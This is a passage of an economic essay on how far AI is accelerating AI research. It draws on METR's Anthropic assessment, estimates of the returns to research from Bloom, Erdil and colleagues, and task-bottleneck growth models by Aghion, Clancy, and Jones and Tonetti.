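In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded that benchmarks and other existing evidence were not enough to measure the automation of AI research. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its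 AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development by September 2026. That is well short of parity on whole jobs, though far more than help with coding.

METR tried to measure how much AI had sped up progress at the company. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses an index of scores across many benchmarks. Scores on this index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

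METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers.

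The acceleration is easier to see when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question. On the public evidence, some acceleration is likely, and a doubling is a reasonable central guess.

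Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it has made researchers about ten times as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from training compute and better algorithms. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their speed must rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

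Other people convert researcher speed into progress very differently. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and put the AI Futures Project's figure at around eight times. Anthropic's statements at the time implied about forty times.

Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast, close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports deserve little weight. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

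Cotra's ten times is a gain in speed, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would partly duplicate one another's work. If lambda is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a company would need about 21 times as many researchers to get the same effect (10 to the power 1/0.75).

Even under the lowest of these conversions, if researchers at Anthropic get five times as much done because of AI, then AI already adds more there than doubling the human staff would. Within one company and one field, that meets MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of parity, although Claude leads only a quarter of the work and the company still needs its researchers. AI can therefore contribute a great deal of research effort before it can do the whole job.

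None of this shows that AI matches human researchers on cost. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks AI companies give their own models something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. The figure is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the best results inside a company are cheap. High costs might not last long, though. If running costs fall tenfold a year, an AI researcher that costs ten times as much as a person would reach equal cost in a year. On the less favourable conversion, it would take two years.

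### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project treated METR's assessment as the most important piece of evidence in its November 2026 update. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier pace. Less than three months before, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4 percent.

All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their simpler extrapolations of research skill, staff reports and Anthropic's automation figures give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extend recent trends at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the last parts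 of a researcher's job are the hardest to automate, all of these dates could be too early.

Even so, these dates are far earlier than the ones Erdil and Besiroglu gave Patel for the full automation of remote work, about 2045 and 2040 respectively. Besiroglu argued that AI had gained one major ability, such as playing complex games or using language, roughly every three years, and that each had required about a thousandfold increase in training compute. AI still lacked several abilities, including staying coherent over long projects and acting independently, and he thought training compute could grow only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold before computing absorbed a sizable share of world output.

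METR's findings count against this reasoning, because the recent acceleration does not seem to come from faster growth in training compute. If progress continued at double its old pace, the roughly 18 years left until Erdil's date would shrink to nine, moving the date up to about 2035, or earlier if progress accelerated further.

Their forecast also sets a higher bar than research parity does. A remote worker has to handle live calls, changing screens and deadlines, and AI still does this badly. Clark describes Realtime-Bench, a test of 50 web tasks and games in which delay affects success. The best model passed 36 percent in real time, though models that reason at length reached nearly 70 or even 80 percent when the test paused while they reasoned. Besiroglu told Patel that he would change his mind substantially if AI could finish an unfamiliar video game or complete long projects in many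 different settings. A mathematician or programmer can usually pause to think, so AI could match human researchers in those fields years before it can do every remote job.

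## Estimating how fast new ideas get harder to find

Besiroglu's increasing-returns argument depends on r, the returns to research. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works if technology is on its steady growth path.

Besiroglu's own figure of about 0.3 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2020), the best-known attempt to measure how much research it takes to keep technology advancing. It concludes that ideas are getting harder to find in the American economy as a whole and in almost every industry it examines.

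### Measuring research productivity

The working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If β is above zero, research productivity falls as technology advances, and the size of the fall gives an estimate of β.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Unlike a headcount, this measure includes spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less. Partly for this reason, they set λ to 1, though dividing by wages does not correct for duplicated work. Lowering λ to 0.75 reduces r only from 0.29 to 0.28, because the estimate of β also falls by about a fifth.

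"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort in the whole American economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 percent a year. Technology grew about 1.5 percent a year on average, and its growth slowed somewhat over the period. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

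For each 1 percent rise in technology, research productivity fell by about 3.4 percent, so β is 3.4. With λ at 1, r is 1/3.4, or 0.29. The blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

### From computer chips to crops

The table gives the working paper's estimates of β, with r calculated as 1/β. Where a field has several estimates, they differ in which research spending the economists counted or which measure of success they used.

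| Field | Period | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −0.9 or 2.5 | 0.4 at the higher β |
| Firms listed on the stock market | three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

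The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity for chips fell 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. β is still far lower for chips than for the economy, because chips also improved far faster. Each doubling of transistors cut research productivity by only about 13 percent, whereas a doubling of technology across the economy would cut it by more than 90 percent.

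Bloom and colleagues do not estimate β for medicine because its value would depend on the units they used to measure health. Research productivity fell over the full period for both cancer and heart disease, but for two groups of cancer studies it first rose substantially, between 1975 and the mid-1980s. So ideas can get easier to find for a while, perhaps because a field is still acquiring its basic tools.

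The firm data cover a wider range of industries, and research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample. But these data are weaker evidence about technology, because the measures of success are growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker, all of which can rise without invention. The main results also leave out decades in which a firm shrank.

Studies of single industries could also mislead because they leave out new fields. Ideas may run out in every field while new fields keep opening up, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed both. The estimate for the whole economy includes the new fields, and research productivity still falls. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that he prefers this estimate for a similar reason, because it averages over all the research that makes the economy more productive. He added that an economy run largely by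 AI would do more of its research on software and chips, so its average could be higher.

### What the technology multiplies

Each value of r in the table describes a different kind of technology, so the values are not interchangeable. For chips, technology means transistors per chip, and for crops it means the harvest per area of land. Doubling the transistors on every chip does not double economic output, so an r of 5 for chips cannot replace 0.29 in a model of the whole economy.

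Estimates for the whole economy can also differ because growth models define technology differently. Some assume that technology multiplies all inputs, so a 1 percent improvement raises output 1 percent. Others assume that it multiplies only labour. If labour has a weight of 0.7 in production, a 1 percent improvement then raises output only 0.7 percent, so technology must have grown faster to explain the same output growth. An r of 0.32 under the first definition becomes 0.46 under the second (0.32 divided by 0.7).

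Bloom and colleagues use the labour-only version in part of their theory, but their productivity data measure output from all inputs together, so their estimate of r fits the first definition. The test that r + d must exceed 1 also uses that definition. Erdil and Besiroglu were therefore right to use 0.32 in the test, since 0.46 would make acceleration look easier than it is.

### Re-estimating the American figure

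In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) return to the American data. They start from the published version of the Bloom estimate, in which β is 3.1 and r is 0.32, and compare four estimation methods.

The first method divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, technology grew 1.41 percent a year and research effort grew 5.15 percent, which gives an r of 0.27. This method can fail when technology is far from its steady path. It would be especially unreliable if innovation moved in cycles like those in the model of Le Van and colleagues.

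Linear regression doesn't need a steady path. Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ + λ × log R − β × log A

A regression can then estimate λ and β from how growth varied as effort and technology changed. But this works only if technology never falls, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm, and measured American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983.

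The third method, maximum likelihood, adds random variation to the equation and finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. The fourth, Bayesian estimation, starts from a range of values considered plausible in advance and uses the data to narrow it. It can give an answer from a single observation, but that answer depends heavily on the starting range.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for the American economy by maximum likelihood and found a value of about 0.25. If λ is positive, the standard error is 0.056, so values between roughly 0.14 and 0.36 fit the data reasonably well. The estimate agrees with the earlier one and looks fairly precise.

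The paper's effective sample of about three applies to estimating λ and β separately, so Besiroglu's remark that the economy-wide figure rests on effectively three data points needs qualifying. Research effort and technology both rose so smoothly that the correlation between them is 0.974. Research could have had a strong effect while ideas got much harder to find, or a weak effect while they got only slightly harder, and the history and r would be nearly the same in both cases.

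The difference would matter after a sudden increase in research. Suppose r is 0.3 and research effort jumps tenfold. Technology at first grows ten times as fast if λ is 1 and β is 3.3, but only twice as fast if λ is 0.3 and β is 1. It eventually gains the same amount in both cases, but takes much longer in the second. It is hard to tell from the American data which case is closer to the truth.

A more basic problem is that the data give only weak evidence that research effort matters at all. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that this measure of effort has no effect on technology. In that case, the ratio of growth rates would compare two unrelated series that both happened to rise.

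The measure of research effort may be poor, which is a more plausible explanation than research doing nothing for technology. The measure comes from national accounts of investment in "intellectual property products", a category that includes music, books and films as well as research. The small standard error should convince only readers who already believe that this spending tracks the research that raises productivity.

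### The chess engine

Erdil and colleagues found better data in Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers and others have improved since 2013. Each proposed change is tested in games between the new version and the existing one, and it becomes part of the program if the new version wins often enough. They measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

The researchers measure technology by converting gains in playing strength into savings of computing power. Chess strength is rated in Elo points, and the Stockfish project has estimated how many points a faster computer adds. The researchers count a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, because the improved program could match the old one with half the computing power.

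The study has 255 observations of efficiency. Effort and efficiency are much less closely correlated than in the American data. The model allows sudden jumps because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling the number of tests would therefore make efficiency grow about 31 percent faster at first. In the long run, a 1 percent rise in testing raises efficiency by 0.83 percent.

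The simple ratio would have put r at 2.4, because efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent. But with r at 0.83, that growth in testing would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, probably because many easy gains were still available. Using the simple ratio wrongly attributes all of this improvement to the growth in testing.

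Here the data do suggest that effort matters (p = 0.004). A model fitted to the first 80 percent of the observations also predicted the rest slightly better when it included effort. Still, contributors may run more tests because the program is already improving quickly, which would explain some of the apparent effect. With a standard error of 0.15, r could also be 1 or slightly higher.

### Other software and AI

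For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by the number of authors who published on each subject, and used the Bayesian method.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
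| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. Even that result is shaky, because its source reported only that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The researchers therefore used the two-year doubling time of computer chips for the algorithms.

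The medians are also close to the simple ratios, such as 1.45 for computer vision. In the chess study, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. Correcting an error of that size would lower the computer vision estimate to about 0.5. A single observation for each field is not enough to check for such an error, so these estimates show that r could plausibly exceed 1 in software, but not that it does.

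Besiroglu told the podcast Hear This Idea that returns in software were perhaps slightly better than in the economy as a whole. The comparison is loose because the software figure measures computing power saved, while the economy-wide figure measures output from all inputs.

Newer work looks at AI software directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine the evidence on software and AI, including Erdil and colleagues' study and a later one by Eth and Davidson (2025). They take it to show that progress would not accelerate under a fixed research effort without further feedback. They also report that the computing power needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

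Calculating r from that requires knowing how fast research effort grew over the same years, and public evidence on this is limited. The simple ratio would give an r of 1.35 if effort doubled every year and 0.85 if it tripled. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies and how those companies divide their spending between people, data and computing power.

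They therefore estimate a slightly different quantity, how much AI research speeds up when AI itself improves. Using a broad index of AI capabilities, they find that each one-point gain has raised research productivity by roughly 9 percent since AI coding agents appeared, short of the 15 percent that their model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. The 9 percent is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they think it has been rising, so it cannot settle the value of r.

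### How an estimate can go wrong

Estimates of effort depend on whose research counts. For chips, Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions. Under the most conservative one, effort rose 8-fold between 1971 and 2014, which would put r at about 7. If only Intel's research counts, effort rose 347-fold, which would put r at 2.6. But Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so much of that increase came from a small company becoming a large one. In any young field, a narrow measure of effort similarly starts near zero and then grows very fast.

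The choice of research measure can even change the direction of the result. Ideas for raising cotton yields became harder to find by one measure and easier to find by the other.

The kind of research people do can also change. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted toward defensive research, which protects their market position but does little to advance technology. Research productivity would then fall even if good ideas were as easy to find as before. If AI researchers worked on discovery instead, their returns could be higher than the historical figure suggests.

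Technology is no easier to measure. Economists calculate its growth as whatever output growth remains after accounting for labour, machines and education, so any measurement error ends up in the estimate. In China, an extreme case given by Erdil and colleagues, productivity grew either 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and 2004 or hardly at all, depending on the output data used. American data are much less disputed, but gains from moving workers and capital to better uses can still be counted as new technology. If such gains made up a quarter of measured productivity growth, an r of 0.27 would fall to 0.20.

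In software, the most worrying omission is the computing power researchers use to run experiments. The estimates for computer vision and the other fields count only authors. For computer vision, the simple ratio implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If computing power for experiments grew 4.5-fold a year, as fast as it did in the largest AI training runs, and mattered as much as people, then combined effort grew 2.9-fold a year, and r would fall from 1.45 to 0.86. If the number of researchers grew while computing power stayed fixed, the return to adding them would be half that, or 0.43.

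The Stockfish study partly avoids this problem, because each test uses computing power as well as someone's idea. But for the same reason, it cannot show what would happen if AI supplied many more ideas while the computing power for testing them stayed the same.

Even with perfect data, the last difficulty is that past values of λ and β might not hold in the future. American research effort took about seventy years to rise 23-fold. AI research effort might rise that much in little more than a year, or in three years at the low end of growth estimates. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is probably worse when research expands suddenly rather than over decades, so λ could be lower than in the past. Technology rose less than fourfold over the period they studied, and nobody knows whether β would stay the same through another tenfold rise.

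### What different values of r would mean

The table shows how technology would respond to the same research effort under three values of r. The first two rows give growth on the steady path, and the others give the result after technology has fully adjusted, which could take decades.

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of technology if effort grows 4 percent a year | 0.4 percent | 1.2 percent | 4 percent |
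| Yearly growth of technology if effort doubles every year | 7 percent | 23 percent | 100 percent |
| Rise in technology from a tenfold rise in effort | 1.3 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| Rise in effort needed to double technology | 1,024 times | 10 times | 2 times |

Even with r at 0.1, research effort that doubled every year would eventually make technology grow several times faster than it does now. So AI could still speed up invention if r is low, as long as the number of AI researchers keeps growing very fast. A low r matters more if that growth stops. If effort rose a thousandfold and then levelled off, the rise would double technology with r at 0.1 and multiply it about eightfold with r at 0.3.

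For the whole economy, an r of 0.3 is a reasonable central value. Erdil and colleagues' estimate is almost three standard errors above 0.1 and far below 1, although the standard error covers only random variation and does not account for possible errors in the effort series. For software, estimates are spread around 1, and plausible corrections for computing power and unusually easy early gains would mostly lower them.

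## Allowing for research tasks that AI cannot do

The returns to research, r, measure how much technology improves when research effort rises. But if AI can do only part of a researcher's job, adding more AI systems may add little research effort. A laboratory with a million AI systems that can analyse data but not run experiments still has to wait for people to do the experiments. Running experiments is then a bottleneck task, one that AI cannot do and that limits the value of the tasks it can do.

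### Steady automation and steady growth

Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has lasted at least 200 years. They begin with Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, in which machines take over more and more of the tasks that make up production. In the long run, output per person grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. If g is 1 percent a year, output per person grows 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 3 percent when they do two thirds. The growth rate stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century, although the model implies that automation should have kept raising it.

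Aghion and colleagues explain this by making tasks harder to substitute for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Zeira's model sets σ to 1. When σ is below 1, the scarce input becomes a bottleneck. Spending shifts toward the tasks that machines have not made cheap, and growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern across industries in 1967. Farming became far more productive, and its share of the economy shrank. Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can grow at a steady rate even when machines do nearly every task, and that similar bottlenecks in research can prevent explosive growth.

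Clancy gives an example in his debate with Besiroglu. Suppose inventing requires a huge number of tasks, all of them essential, and machines take over half of them and do them instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks stay idle, invention goes no faster, because the other tasks take as long as before. If they retrain for the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many people, and invention takes half the time.

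Clancy then supposes that machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, and that ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1 percent more hours every year. The people whom machines replace supply the extra hours, so growth stays constant. This could explain why a century of automation did not accelerate growth.

Complete automation, by contrast, could make progress accelerate. *What if we could automate invention?* (Clancy, 2026) measures progress by the energy a civilisation can use, and assumes that each tenfold increase takes twice as much inventing as the one before. If people do all the inventing and their number doubles every century, each increase takes a century. If robots do all of it and each increase lets the economy build ten times as many robots, each increase takes a fifth as long as the last, so they take 100 years, then 20, then 4, then less than one. This acceleration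 disappears if people must still do a sufficiently important part of the work.

### The ceiling on research effort

A formula shows how much AI could add when some tasks remain with people. Suppose all research tasks are equally important and x is the amount of work done on each. With a constant elasticity of substitution, total research effort is:

R = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At first, L researchers spread themselves evenly over all the tasks, which gives a research effort of L. AI then takes over a fraction f of the tasks and does an unlimited amount of work on them. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so these tasks now add zero to the average and no longer hold anything back. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, which raises the work on each from L to L/(1−f). Research effort becomes:

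R = [(1−f) × (L/(1−f))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−f)^(1/(σ−1))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the same term for labour productivity in the whole economy. The table shows by what factor research effort could rise.

| Share of tasks AI does | σ close to 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 75 percent | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 100 |
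| 90 percent | 10 | 27 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |

When σ is close to 0, the whole gain comes from moving people to the tasks AI cannot do, as in Clancy's example. At higher values, abundant AI work on some tasks also partly makes up for scarcity in others. For instance, a chemist might run fewer experiments if AI can choose the promising ones in advance.

The value of σ matters a great deal, and the evidence on it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily machines replace labour in ordinary production, and argue that the figure for tasks should be lower because those estimates also include firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent while computing power grew enormously, as one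 would expect if σ is below 1. None of this evidence measures substitution between research tasks, so using 0.3 for research is an assumption.

Reaching the ceiling also requires unlimited AI work. Suppose that AI does 75 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5. If AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people used to, research effort rises 7.3-fold. A hundred times as much work raises it 14-fold, close to the 16-fold ceiling. Running more copies could then add little, but teaching AI to do another 15 percent of the tasks, for a total of 90 percent, would raise the ceiling to 100-fold.

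These ceilings apply to research effort, and the effect on technology is smaller. With r at 0.3, a hundredfold rise in effort eventually raises the level of technology only fourfold. It does not permanently raise the growth rate, so if people keep a fixed share of the tasks, growth eventually falls back.

The formula also assumes that companies keep paying for the human part of research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI helps rivals take over an inventor's market more quickly. Investing in human research then becomes less profitable, and growth could slow or even stop. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find a milder version of this problem. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies in their model may at first try more radical inventions, then turn to small improvements because rivals would soon replace anything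 they made. Both results are theoretical, but they are reasons to think actual gains could fall short of the ceiling.

### How fast AI takes over the tasks

The same formula applies to the whole economy if the tasks are those of production in general. The growth rate then depends heavily on how long the rise in output takes. A hundredfold rise averages 26 percent a year if it takes 20 years, but less than 5 percent a year if it takes a century.

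Besiroglu relied on this in his reply to Clancy, arguing that a sceptic must do more than point out that some bottleneck tasks exist. The sceptic would have to show that AI cannot do a large share of tasks, perhaps 25 percent or more, and that automation would take something like a century. Alternatively, the sceptic could argue that AI is a very poor substitute for human labour, but Besiroglu saw little evidence for that. The objection therefore requires a list of tasks, an estimate of their share and a value for σ.

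He thought AI could raise output ten- to a hundredfold even if people kept a quarter of the tasks. A tenfold increase is reasonable under the formula, which caps the increase at about sevenfold when σ is 0.3 and sixteenfold when σ is 0.5. A hundredfold increase requires σ to be about 0.7, at the top of the range of estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite.

Besiroglu also expected computing power to grow so fast that AI could do 90 percent of tasks no more than a few decades after it could do 20 percent. With σ at 0.5, going from 20 to 90 percent raises the ceiling 64-fold. Over 30 years, that averages 15 percent a year, which is far faster than rich countries have ever grown but half the rate usually considered explosive.

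He added that bottlenecks might delay explosive growth rather than prevent it, because investors would have more reason to automate whatever remained expensive.

Clancy answered that investors had the same incentive with earlier machines. Companies could in principle have built as many industrial robots and computers as they liked, and rising wages made automation more profitable. Research spending also grew, but economic growth did not speed up.

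This is good evidence that automation at its past pace does not cause acceleration, and Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth probably needs automation that is faster or complete. The ceiling formula shows how much faster. Let a be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year. The ceiling then rises by a/(1−σ) percent a year, and on the steady path:

growth rate of A = r × (growth rate of human researchers + a/(1−σ))

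Jones and Tonetti estimate that a, the share of remaining tasks automated each year, has averaged 1.7 percent in American business since 1950. With r and σ both at 0.3, automating research at that pace adds 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of technology. If AI took over 20 percent of the remaining tasks each year, automation would add 8.6 points. People would still do about a tenth of the tasks after 11 years, so progress could be very fast long before automation was complete.

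For the same reason, growth may not need complete automation to explode. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So the century of steady growth supports Clancy's argument only if AI takes over tasks at about the same pace as earlier machines did.

### Projections from past automation

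Jones and Tonetti have made the most detailed attempt to measure that pace. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and in private business as a whole, then judge which tasks machines were doing in each decade. In private business, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

They combine these shares with official data on output, labour and machines. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving as they did, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 percent lower.

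Jones and Tonetti then calculate how much output would rise if AI did some kinds of work in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. They put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

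This calculation assumes everyone stays in their current job. If displaced office workers moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available there, the gain would be about 48 percent, which is still small for a technology that can do everything a person can do at a computer.

Jones and Tonetti's projections add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. The model sets λ to 1 and β to 3, so r is a third, close to the estimates for the American economy. It also assumes that people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year.

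In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they can, but if 3 percent of tasks always need a person, it eventually falls toward 0.5 percent, the rate at which people improve.

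In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth begins at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful by then.

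The slow version depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If automation had happened at half the measured rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

The model's long-run result is also very sensitive to its assumptions. Growth eventually explodes if a measure of feedback exceeds 1, a test much like r + d > 1. The measure is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti's approximation implies that raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 2 percent a year would push the slow version past 1. Even at 0.95, growth would reach 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. The data therefore do not show whether growth will explode, but they support a forecast of slow growth over the next few decades if automation continues at its old pace.

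That condition now looks doubtful. If cognitive work makes up about half of the tasks that people still do, automating all of it at 1.7 percent a year would take about 41 years. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will be able to do it all before 2028, and companies would probably not need four decades to adopt it. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

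A more basic limitation is that the model uses a single automation process for both goods and ideas, so AI cannot take over research any sooner than the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and caring for a patient with dementia at night, none of which is part of designing a computer chip. AI could match human researchers in some fields while people still did most such jobs. Technology would then advance faster than in the slow version, though the economy as a whole might not grow faster.

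Charles Jones is less committed to the slow version in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). He describes two possibilities for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI automates AI research, then designs better robots, and growth accelerates sharply. In the other, AI keeps growth near 2 percent, as electricity and computers did. He considers both plausible and expects something in between, in which growth might exceed 5 percent a year once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links.

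His main example is economics, his own profession. An economist's desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because a person must still decide which model to build and which hypothesis to test. This explains very well why earlier computers had limited effects, but it is less convincing as a prediction because AI can increasingly make such choices.

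*AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay, discloses that Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the essay was already in proof. He has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The job is unlikely to have influenced the essay's argument, which he had finished before the offer, but the job does matter for anything he has written on the subject since.

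### Gains by research field

The limit on how much AI can speed up research must differ by field, because a statistician can do almost everything at a computer while a biologist has to grow cells. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

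He is also a lead author, with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff, of Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which estimates the gains for individual fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) covers these estimates and separate work by the economist Alex Imas.

The estimates cover two scenarios. In the first, researchers make full use of what AI can already do. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), AI would then take over 27 to 52 percent of the human hours in a research project, depending on the field, with a median of 38 percent. Research output would rise 2.02-fold in statistics and 1.96-fold in computer science. These figures are cautious. When AI does 52 percent of the work, the ceiling formula gives a 2.1-fold rise with σ close to 0 and a fourfold rise with σ at 0.5.

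In the second scenario, AI does every non-physical research task. Output in statistics and computer science then rises 15- or 16-fold, but EconoTimes reports only three- or fourfold gains in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work becomes the bottleneck. If r were 0.3 in all these fields, technology would eventually rise about 2.3-fold in the first two and 1.4- to 1.5-fold in the others. The gain in computer science could be much larger, because r is probably closer to 1 for software.

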